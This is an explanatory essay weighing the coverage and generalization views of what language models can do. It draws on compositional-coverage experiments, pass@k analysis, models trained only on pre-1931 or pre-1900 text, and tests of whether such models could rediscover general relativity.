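# What the coverage view and the generalization view of language models predict about future AI capability

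## The two views and where their predictions part

The coverage view and the generalization view are two accounts of what large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can and cannot do. According to the coverage view, a model's competence extends about as far as its training data covers and fades beyond it. According to the generalization view, training produces skills and procedures that work on tasks unlike anything in the data. Both views fit most present-day use. For example, a model's success at drafting a lease or fixing a common programming error is consistent with either view, because its training data contains thousands of leases and errors. The views differ on tasks without a close precedent, such as developing a new scientific idea, designing a machine nobody has built, or practicing a craft nobody has written about. Much of what people hope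 or fear from future AI consists of such tasks, so the two views lead to different forecasts.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In pre-training, developers run the network over trillions of tokens, many of them from the internet, and adjust the numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user supplies, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

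In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a problem, a procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a verifier, which is a program, proof checker, experiment or judge that establishes whether an answer is right. If the task is to write a sorting function, the verifier can be a set of test lists and their correct orderings.

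Pre-training rewards a model for matching text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning with a verifier rewards correct answers even if no one has ever written them down, so it could teach a model to produce answers that aren't in its training data. Or it could only raise the odds of good answers that the base model already gave occasionally.

### The coverage view

In its strict form, the coverage view holds that a model solves a task if its training data contains that task or something very like it, and otherwise fails. This form is mainly useful as a limiting case, because it gives sharp predictions. The moderate form holds that a model can also combine pieces of the data in ways that no document shows, but does badly on tasks it can't solve this way.

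Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method of pre-training language models in 2018 and teaches the fast.ai course on machine learning, defended the moderate form on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2026. He credits models with a good deal of creativity in combining what they have absorbed, and he thinks nobody yet knows the limits of this because the data is so large and its parts can be combined in so many ways. But he denies that models do well outside the data. He compares this to fitting a curve to a set of points, where the curve is reliable between the points but goes off in an arbitrary direction past the last one. Howard does research and development for a living, and a model types about 90% of his new code. He said that several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to missing the basic premises of the problem. When he asks for a design that few people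 have attempted before, he gets a design for something that looks similar, which is worst when the purpose of the project is to get away from the similar thing.

One of Howard's examples shows how much the moderate coverage view can accommodate. Anthropic's model Claude had written a compiler for the language C in another language, Rust. Howard classed this as translation between parts of the training data, which contains plenty of Rust and plenty of code built on LLVM, the framework under many existing C compilers. He may well be right. But if recombination can be that abstract, it is hard to name a human invention that falls outside it, and people end up calling tasks "outside the training data" only after a model fails at them. The moderate view therefore makes predictions only if its holders specify what counts as outside the training data before the test.

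Missing context could also explain Howard's daily failures. A research project relies on a lot of unwritten knowledge, such as which approaches its members have tried and why they gave them up. A model that lacks this knowledge may solve a neighbouring problem competently and look stupid doing it. Writing the missing context into the prompt would show whether the failure persists, and an anecdote without that test fits either view.

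### The generalization view

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the head of Anthropic states the generalization view just as plainly. Patel asked why AI companies pay for so many specialised training environments, some of which teach a model to use a single office program, if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic gathers such data "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill" but to get generalization. He cited the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, as a precedent. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and transferred poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression, though Amodei said it had never seen that exact thing. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize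 in the same way as its training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to a wide range of tasks.

The purchases of training environments that prompted Patel's question are weak evidence for either view. A company would buy the environments to cover more tasks if it believed the coverage view, and to make training broader if it believed the generalization view.

Amodei holds a moderate form of the generalization view. He has some doubt about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that emphasizing verification implies a lack of faith in generalization, since people improve at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from verifiable tasks to others, and that in the bad case the transfer would be partial.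 He gave no figures, and his company sells the models. He also granted that models need trillions of words, far more than a person does, and called this a real puzzle that probably does not matter.

In a stricter version, models surpass every person whose writing they learned from. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued for this in a 2023 interview with Patel. To predict text very well, he said, a network has to capture what produced it, including the thoughts and habits of the people who wrote it. The network could then extrapolate to how a person of far greater insight would act, even though no such person exists. He added that this should work to a decent degree but not indefinitely. By November 2025 his emphasis had changed. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of a later conversation with Patel, he held that current models generalize dramatically worse than people,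 and gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. That observation contradicts the claim that present models already have human-like generalization, but it is compatible with claims about what prediction could achieve in principle.

### Three meanings of coverage

People who argue about coverage use the word for three quantities, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

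Input coverage, the everyday sense of coverage, is how close a task is to examples in the training data. The answer depends on how one chooses to measure closeness. A word problem with new names and numbers is far from the original if one counts shared phrases, but close to it if one compares the reasoning. Real tasks can also be close to the training data in some respects and far from it in others. For example, a request for a Fortran program that schedules ferries around a village festival combines a well-documented language and type of problem with a festival that perhaps no document mentions.

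Compositional coverage is the set of inputs that one can reach from training examples by swapping parts that the data shows to be interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, made this exact. They considered tasks with a hidden intermediate step, where two inputs x₁ and x₂ determine a result b, and b together with a third input x₃ determines the answer:

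t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In questions about film directors, for example, the data may show that the director of *Jaws* and the director of *E.T.* have the same birthplace and year of birth. A learner can then treat the two descriptions as interchangeable and work out the spouse of the director of *E.T.* from a document about the director of *Jaws*. The paper defines two fragments as functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the data and the outputs agree in every one of them. The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of all inputs that a series of swaps of equivalent fragments connects to at least one training example. It depends only on the data, so a researcher can compute it before training any model.

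For their main experiment, Chang and colleagues made f₁ and f₂ random tables over 50 tokens, so that the model could not rely on meaning or arithmetic. They used 70% of each table in training and trained a small transformer, the standard type of language model network, from scratch on 10,000 examples. On inputs outside coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long it trained. Inside coverage, it mastered items with many supporting contexts earlier than items with few. A single shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 examples, every test item whose steps had appeared in training was already inside coverage at k = 1, but the model reached full success on such items only near 20,000 examples.

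They also proved that a learner relying on swaps alone needs on the order of n^c examples to perform perfectly on combinations of familiar steps, where n is the number of tokens and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent they measured was 2.26. It barely changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), so the data requirement grew about as fast for the larger model as for the smaller one.

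An earlier version, *The Coverage Principle* (2025), presented coverage as a necessary condition for compositional generalization. The current version rightly limits this claim to learners that rely on swaps. Learners can also generalize by using general properties of an operation, such as the fact that the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, or the reuse of one operation at several places in a chain. Both are common in ordinary language, mathematics and programming, but the experiment's random tables exclude them by design. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models don't generalize beyond coverage when swapping is the only route available, but leaves open how often real tasks are like that.

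Output coverage is the probability that a model, before further training, gives to correct full solutions of a task. It concerns what comes out of the model, whatever went in. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, a different paper with the same main title, studied it through what they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from a reference distribution π, for instance a distribution of good answers, and π̂ is the model. The profile is the share of draws to which the model gives at most 1/N of their reference probability, so a low value is good. If a good answer has probability 0.2 in the reference and 0.0001 in the model, the ratio is 2,000, so the answer counts as missing at N = 1,000 and as present at N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues proved that this quantity governs the success of Best-of-N,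 which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The average prediction error that developers track in pre-training is a weaker guide to that success. In a graph-reasoning task, coverage could get worse during training even as the model's overall fit to the data kept improving.

Their theory assumes that the data contains high-scoring answers to the task with some minimum probability. It explains how a model gets its coverage from its data, but it is not evidence for or against models being able to go beyond that data.

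The usual way to estimate output coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning rely heavily on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, a single answer is almost always wrong, but 1,024 answers include a correct one 64% of the time. If p is one in a million, 1,024 answers include a correct one only about 0.1% of the time, so an experimenter will usually see a score of zero, just as for a task the model could never do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore refers to "effective" support, relative to a sampling budget, and warns that on tasks with few possible answers, a large k also picks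 up lucky guesses.

### A billion chains

The two views can make very different predictions about the same model. Suppose a field of work has 1,000 elementary skills, and each task is a chain of three skills in order. There are 1,000³, or a billion, such chains, so 50 million distinct training examples cover at most 5% of them. On the strict coverage view, the model should solve about 5% of chains drawn at random. On the generalization view, the model has learned the individual skills. If it performs each skill with 98% reliability and the errors are independent, it should solve 0.98³, or about 94%, of chains drawn at random, including chains that no one has ever written down.

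Compositional coverage predicts a success rate in between, which depends on how many chains have the same effect. Let q be the share of unseen chains connected to a training example by swaps. The success rate is then about 5% + 95% × q, ignoring execution errors. If every chain has a distinct effect, q is zero and the prediction falls back to 5%. If q is 0.4, the prediction is 43%.

The other extreme is a field built like the task of Chang and colleagues, which also has a billion possible inputs when there are 1,000 tokens. A million different openings lead to only 1,000 intermediate results, so each opening has about a thousand interchangeable partners. By their formula, the task needs between 1 million and 32 million examples, depending on k. Scaling up their observed threshold of 20,000 examples at 50 tokens by the measured exponent gives roughly 17 million, though an extrapolation that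 long is only a guide. By either estimate 50 million examples are enough, so q is close to 1 and compositional coverage predicts nearly the same success as the generalization view. A high score on new chains in such a field would therefore not refute the moderate coverage view.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, ran experiments close to this example. They trained small transformers on chains of two to six operations and tested them on other chains of the same operations. Some models learned to give only the final output, while others also learned to write out each intermediate result. In one set of tasks, the operations were random one-to-one tables, so no two chains had the same overall effect. Models that gave only the final output learned their training chains but scored exactly zero on new ones at every length, as the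 strict coverage view predicts. Models with the same architecture, trained on the same operations but taught to write out the steps, were nearly perfect on new chains, as the generalization view predicts.

In another set the operations were simple manipulations of text, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and many chains did overlap in effect. The accuracy of the final-output models rose from near zero when no test chain had an equivalent in training to between 70% and 80% when all of them did. Compositional coverage predicts this dependence on q. However, Pruthi and colleagues used a loose standard, counting two chains as equivalent if their outputs agreed on as little as 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95%, the models solved 84% of the test chains that had no equivalent in training by that standard. They attribute this to partial equivalences that the stricter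 standard misses. A proponent of the generalization view could instead call it transfer from partial resemblance, which is also consistent with the data.

Step-by-step models also depend on the training data, but they need less of it. Their accuracy fell as the positions and neighbours of each operation in the test differed more from those in training. In the example of 1,000 skills, this would not be a problem if the training chains were random, because each skill would appear in each position about 50,000 times. But people perform certain steps in a customary order, so a model may fail when a task puts last a step that always comes first in the data. Still, there are only 3,000 pairings of a skill with a position, compared with a billion chains. Chang and colleagues similarly found that, for tasks that chain three operations, writing out the intermediate results lowered the exponent of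 the data requirement from 2.58 to 1.76.

Chang and colleagues also built a task in which one input affects the answer by two routes, as the choice of material for a bridge affects both its weight and its cost. Their models failed to master it even when the training set contained most of the possible combinations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did little better, and writing out the steps helped only partly. Planning and design problems often have this two-route structure, which is a reason to expect difficulties there that the calculation 0.98³ does not account for.

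The 94% figure also depends on the assumption that a model that can perform each step can string the steps together. Qu tested this with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits and one that adds three to the first digit. After training on each operation alone, all three models performed both almost perfectly. On 150 held-out problems that needed two to four operations in sequence, with 64 attempts at each, none produced a correct solution. Training on 100 examples of combined operations raised first-attempt success to about 5% in two models and 55% in the third, and 300 examples raised it to between 19% and 96%. Models evidently have to learn to combine operations, and they can learn it from few examples, at least with two operations that allow only 22 different sequences.

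The experiment also separates output coverage from mastery of the steps. Reinforcement learning right after the single-operation training did not improve two of the models, which had produced no full solutions to reward. The third model improved, and Qu traced the improvement to the 6 of 2,000 training problems that the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts.

Larger models show some of the same pattern. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs. The model improved a lot on new versions of functions when the fine-tuning data included another version of the same function, and very little otherwise. The researchers do not claim that equivalence explains all of that gain, since real programs differ in too many ways at once.

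Such tests are harder to interpret when the tasks are long, because small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. Both views therefore predict failures on long tasks. The informative tests are short tasks whose steps the model performs well individually, but whose combination has no close equivalent in the training data.

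### What each view predicts

Frontier research and engineering both include tasks on each side of Howard's distinction. Many open problems can be solved by combining two known methods from different fields, and many new machines are new arrangements of standard parts. A model's success on such tasks counts against the strict coverage view but not the moderate form. An idea or design that nobody can trace to a combination of earlier ones would count against the moderate form, if somebody had classed the task as out of reach beforehand.

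Some knowledge has hardly been written down, such as how an experienced operator can hear that one particular machine is about to fail. No procedure, however general, can produce facts that are in neither the data nor the prompt, so all three positions predict that a model will fail at this task if it gets no observations. If a user supplies recordings and outcomes, the generalization view predicts that the model will learn from them, much as it continued the list of house prices.

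Self-generated tasks are training problems that a model proposes and whose solutions a verifier checks. They complicate the coverage view because every checked solution adds to the data. Under the moderate form of the view, coverage can then grow one recombination at a time, as long as the verifier remains reliable. The two views disagree about whether a model trained on a million of its own programming problems also becomes better at tasks outside the checked domain, such as negotiating or judging historical evidence.

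A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gain despite continued investment, in one domain or in general. The coverage view implies a plateau only when combined with further premises about how much new data people and verifiers can supply. On the generalization view, thin coverage is no reason to expect a plateau, though limits on money or hardware, or weak verification, might still cause one. Amodei gives a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from wars and similar accidents, his remaining fundamental doubt is about tasks without a verifier.

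In the table, a dagger marks a prediction that two or more views share within a row. A result that confirms such a prediction is not evidence for one of those views over another.

| Case | Strict coverage view | Moderate coverage view | Generalization view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research: recombining published ideas | Failure | Success † | Success † |
| Frontier research: an idea that no recombination reaches | Failure † | Failure † | Some success, growing with better training |
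| Unprecedented engineering: new arrangement of familiar parts | Failure | Success † | Success † |
| Unprecedented engineering: unfamiliar design | Failure † | Failure †, often a copy of the nearest known design | Success once the model has the project's context |
| Unwritten domain: no observations in the prompt | Failure † | Failure † | Failure † |
| Unwritten domain: observations in the prompt | Failure | Success only where it resembles a written domain | Success on much of it |
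| Self-generated tasks: effect inside the checked domain | Gains on near copies of practised tasks only | Broad gains as checked solutions extend coverage † | Broad gains † |
| Self-generated tasks: effect outside it | None † | Little or none † | Gains through transfer |
| Plateau in domains with a verifier | Yes, once new examples run short | Not while checked tasks extend coverage † | Not from thin coverage † |
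| Plateau in domains without a verifier | Yes, once new text runs short † | Yes, once new text runs short † | No, or a later and milder one |

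## Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cites the question as one reason to build vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls Hassabis's question the AGI Einstein test, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

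The strict coverage view implies that the model must fail, because no text from 1911 contains the theory. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) formalizes this position by defining a "Past Information Boundary" from a model's training data and the dates of that data, and holds that the model's knowledge cannot extend beyond it. The generalization view predicts that a sufficiently capable model could succeed, but doesn't specify how capable it would have to be.

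The moderate coverage view makes no prediction until its holders decide whether general relativity is a recombination of earlier ideas. By the end of 1911, physicists had special relativity, a calculus for curved spaces, an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's argument that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. It is defensible to call the finished theory a combination of these, but also to call it more than that, since Einstein needed four more years, and published a version he later gave up, before he found the right equations.

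A present-day model can't take the test, because its training data is full of general relativity. Telling it to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out. A vintage model avoids this problem because the dates of its training texts rule out later material. Python dates from 1991, for example, so a researcher knows without searching that a corpus of books from before 1931 contains no Python programs. The corpus does contain algebra and ciphers, which a holder of the moderate view may count as related material. *InquiTree* (2026) applies similar logic to present-day models by comparing papers from before and after their cutoff dates, but a paper that appears a few months after a cutoff can closely resemble papers in the training data.

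### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the public domain cutoff in the United States. For comparison, they used the same architecture and amount of computation to train a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. On average, talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

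Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and web-trained models at several scales on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the researchers scored the models by pass@100. The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, whose data includes code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

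In the example that Levine and colleagues single out, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying a line of that function and changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model could also have made the change by accident in one of its 100 attempts. If it copied the line every time and made this one change by accident in 1% of its copies, it would have a 63% chance of passing the exercise at least once. It would help to know how many of the 100 attempts contained the change, and whether the model also changes the sign in exercises where that is wrong, but they don't report either.

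These results count against the strict coverage view, which predicts that the model would write no correct programs. They fit the moderate coverage view well because the model stayed close to the examples in front of it. The generalization view predicts the rise with scale, but better copying and editing alone would produce the same rise. If larger vintage models began to write programs of several steps that resemble none of the examples, that would favor the generalization view over the moderate one. Levine and colleagues concede that the ability is still far from notable.

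### Fine-tuning on software repairs

*talkie-1930-coder*, a model card (the page that documents a published model) by ricdomolm, describes another experiment with the vintage model. The developer fine-tuned talkie, or trained it further on a narrower dataset, using 100,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of automatically generated repair tasks in real Python code. Each trajectory records the files an AI agent read, the commands it ran and the edits it made while working on a task. The 1930 model then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. It solved 4.48% of them in a single attempt. The web twin solved 5.75%, according to ricdomolm's companion card, *talkie-web-coder*.

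The two cards list the same data, optimizer, learning rate and number of training steps. The one difference is that the developer reset the web model's chat tokens, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, before training. The cards give error bars of ± 0.69 percentage points for the 1930 model and ± 1.04 for the web model. These match the standard deviation between test runs, which measures how much single runs vary, not how uncertain the averages are. The 1930 model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks in its five runs, and the web model solved 31, 23 and 23 in its three. The averages differ by 1.27 points, or fewer than six tasks, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.67 points. With so few runs, the gap could easily be chance. It could also be a real advantage, and because both scores are low, this gap would mean the web model solves at least a quarter more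 tasks. Each figure also describes only one fine-tuned model, so repeating the fine-tuning could change the gap.

These low, nearly equal scores do show that a model can learn to make a few real software repairs without having seen a computer program in pre-training. They also show that the web twin's large advantage on HumanEval mostly disappears, at least on this test, once both models have studied the same 100,000 trajectories. The coverage view easily explains this, because the trajectories cover the kind of task on the test. On the generalization view, skills learned from old books may have made the trajectories easier to learn from. Training a network of the same design on the same trajectories, but with no pre-training, would help decide between these explanations. If it also solved about 4%, the old books would have contributed nothing.

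Both models may also share a limitation that hides the effect of their different pre-training data. The card for a converted version of the base model, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, gives a context window of 2,048 tokens, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The fine-tuning used sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, so talkie had to learn to handle long documents as well as Python, and a twin with the same architecture probably did too. Much smaller models can score well above 5%. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports 18.6% and 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after similar fine-tuning. These models started from modern Qwen 3 bases, which suggests that rich pre-training matters a lot, but they also learned from 400,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

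### Physics for a model from 1900

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, from a project called Machina Mirabilis, comes closer to Hassabis's question. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which covers neither relativity nor quantum theory. According to the card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then continued the training on physics texts, fine-tuned the model on physics questions and answers, and applied reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model was given observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as radioactive decay or the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It was rewarded for reasoning about why the old physics could not explain them. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and the card lists a later version as the best.

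The task is much easier than the one Einstein faced. A prompt that presents an observation as a contradiction already reveals that the accepted theory is wrong and where it fails. Physicists around 1900 had to work out which of many odd results mattered. Explaining why a theory fails is also different from producing its replacement. The photoelectric effect shows that something is wrong with the wave theory of light, but Einstein still had to propose that light comes in packets whose energy depends on its frequency.

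The rewards also draw on physics from after 1900, whether a person, a list of reference answers or a modern language model is used to judge which explanations are promising. Over many rounds of training, they can steer the model towards the modern answer even though its training data contains no modern text. If the model then answers that light comes in packets, the rewards may have led it there. Hla's model card warns users to expect good performance only on physics prompts, and recommends a different version for general conversation. This is narrow competence in the kind of question the model practised, which the moderate coverage view predicts and the generalization view doesn't rule out in so small a model.

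### How much can these models do?

Luo and colleagues trained their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Because the corpus is small, they trained the model on it for about two and a half passes. They tested the base models on ARC-Challenge, which consists of hard grade-school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description from four options. They also made a narrower version of HellaSwag with only the items on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in 1800s prose. Guessing scores about 25% on each test. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, both trained on web text, serve as comparisons.

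| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag, timeless subjects | HellaSwag, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

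Luo and colleagues take TypewriterLM's ARC-Challenge score as a sign of nontrivial reasoning, but a score three points above guessing is weak support for that claim. The base version of GPT-1900 does no better than guessing. A model that can't answer school science questions would fail to derive general relativity whatever its training data covered, so its failure is very weak evidence about the limits of learning from old text.

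Rewriting the items in the old style lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12 points and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about 4 points each, so it did not simply make the questions harder. As the coverage view predicts, familiar scenes are harder for a model when the prose is unfamiliar. But Qwen3-4B still scored far above chance, so much of its competence carried over. Its lead over talkie fell from 15 points to under 2. Tests written in modern English therefore understate what vintage models can do.

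Some other tests make these models look more capable than they are. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie's base model led every category when models were scored on which of several given answers they assigned the highest probability. When models had to write their own answers, as they would to derive a theory, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

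### Later facts in old corpora

A vintage model controls coverage only if nothing from after the cutoff enters the corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered theirs with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but some later documents got through. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The final model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts usually come from modern introductions to old books and from documents with wrong dates.

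One way to look for leakage is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events. If a model gives a description the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

surprise = −log₂ P / (length of the description in bytes)

Levine and colleagues computed this surprise for nearly 5,000 events. For talkie, it rises after 1930, most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found similar rises in other vintage models but none in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. These rises confirm that the cutoffs are broadly real, but an average over thousands of events can obscure a few that leaked into the training data.

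Luo and colleagues therefore also tested the models on individual events. The chat version of talkie gave correct details and the correct year for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. Ignoring the year, it gave correct details for 0.9% of the later events. TypewriterLM recalled at most 0.1% of later events under the strict standard, which required the correct year. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks, because the model recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events and so would also fail to recall most later events that had leaked into its training data.

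Leakage of this kind hardly matters for the Python test, because a stray page about the United Nations doesn't teach a model to program. But it could invalidate Hassabis's test, because a single popular account of general relativity would give away the answer. Luo and colleagues traced the leakage to library records that sometimes date a journal by the year of its first issue, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 can pass the filter. TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in this way. Discussions of relativity could get through the same way, since many of the journals that published them were also founded well before 1913.

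### What would make the test decisive

When a model trained only on old text fails, the result is hard to interpret because the model may be too small or its training text poorly scanned. A success is also hard to interpret if later text leaked into the training data, the prompts contained hints, or modern judges assessed the answers. A decisive experiment has to deal with both sets of problems, and some remedies for one set make the other worse.

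Every text from 1930 comes from a printed page, and conventional character recognition garbles many of these texts. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such scans reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Recognition software based on modern language models makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents, so Levine and colleagues are building their own. For now, talkie and its twin differ in text quality and subject matter as well as in date. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff date. Researchers could get closer to such a model by adding artificial scanning errors to web text and matching the vintage model's mix of books, newspapers and journals.

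Modern influence is harder to assess during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat partner. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate conversations for it. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour, and the 7B version spoke in listicles after post-training. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, talkie's base model identified 2.9% of events before its cutoff under the strict standard, while the chat version identified 34.5%. Most of that gain probably came from learning how to answer questions, but some of the facts could have come from Claude. TypewriterLM's developers allowed only answers whose words appear in the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", though Claude Opus still wrote some of the questions. This objection doesn't apply to the software-repair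 result, since ricdomolm started from the base model.

The test should also cover more than general relativity, because success or failure on a single discovery would leave plenty of room for argument. Levine and colleagues suggest adding later inventions and papers, including Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. Before the test, historians of science could sort a hundred such cases into those that recombine known ideas and those that arguably don't. Success only on the recombinations would support the moderate coverage view, while success on both groups would support the generalization view.

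The prompts should also include false alarms. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. A model like GPT-1900 that proposes new physics for every reported anomaly would fail on N-rays, and its success with the photoelectric effect would then mean less.

A numerical prediction would be better evidence than a judge's impression of the answers. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the sun should bend by 0.83 seconds of arc, while general relativity gives about 1.7. A model that gives the smaller number may be repeating the literature of 1911, but a sound derivation of the larger one would be hard to explain unless the model had worked out the new theory. The experimenters would also have to report how many answers they sampled and how they chose among them. If one answer in 10,000 contains the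 right equations and a modern physicist picks it out, the physicist has contributed to the discovery.

Scale is the hardest condition to meet. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 15 times as many. Levine and colleagues announced a GPT-3-level vintage model for summer 2026, but in mid-September their project page still described it as a plan. In a paper from that month, Yakura and colleagues call talkie one of the largest models of its kind. In a Polish overview from October, *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, Wilkowski (2026) concludes that there is still too little ready-to-use historical text for very large models.

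Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might still be too weak, since the original ChatGPT could not do a physicist's work even with general relativity in its training data. Giving the same prompts to a web twin of the same size would settle this point. If the twin can't reconstruct the theory despite having been trained on descriptions of it, the vintage model's failure shows only that both models are too weak. A cutoff of 1911 also leaves less text than one of 1930, and an English-only corpus lacks most of the relevant physics, which was published in German. The test as Hassabis framed it may therefore be informative only if the model passes.

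Later cutoffs would ease the shortage of text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, built mainly for financial forecasting, which train on about 100 billion tokens per year of cutoff and have at most 4 billion parameters. Far more digital text exists for these years, free of scanning errors, so a developer could build a much larger model with a cutoff of, say, 2010 and test it on the discoveries of the following decade. However, the training data would be closer to the test, because the preliminary work for a discovery of 2012 was often already in print by 2010.

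## Frontier research: known ideas recombined and new ideas

Current models can't take Hassabis's test, but they can attempt research problems that nobody has solved. The solution to such a problem shouldn't be in any training data, so developers don't have to filter it out. By December 2026 models had proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, contrary to the strict coverage view, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. Choosing between the moderate coverage view and the generalization view requires knowing what kind of novelty the proofs needed.

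### Four kinds of novelty

Some research solves an open problem with known methods, for instance by pushing a familiar calculation further than before. Some links ideas from fields that had little to do with each other, as Descartes did when he described curves by equations. More rarely, a researcher introduces a concept new to the field, such as Galois's idea of studying an equation through the symmetries of its solutions. Research also requires choosing questions worth asking. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers almost as an aside in a ten-page paper of 1859 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), and it occupied mathematicians for the next 167 years.

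The moderate coverage view and the generalization view both allow for models that solve problems by known methods and find links between fields, but the moderate view gives a reason to expect fewer links. The models of Chang and colleagues needed several shared contexts before they treated two fragments as interchangeable, and two fields have few shared contexts if their members never read each other's work. Links should therefore be easier to find where somebody has already partly made the connection. On the generalization view, a model that understands both fields doesn't need this help.

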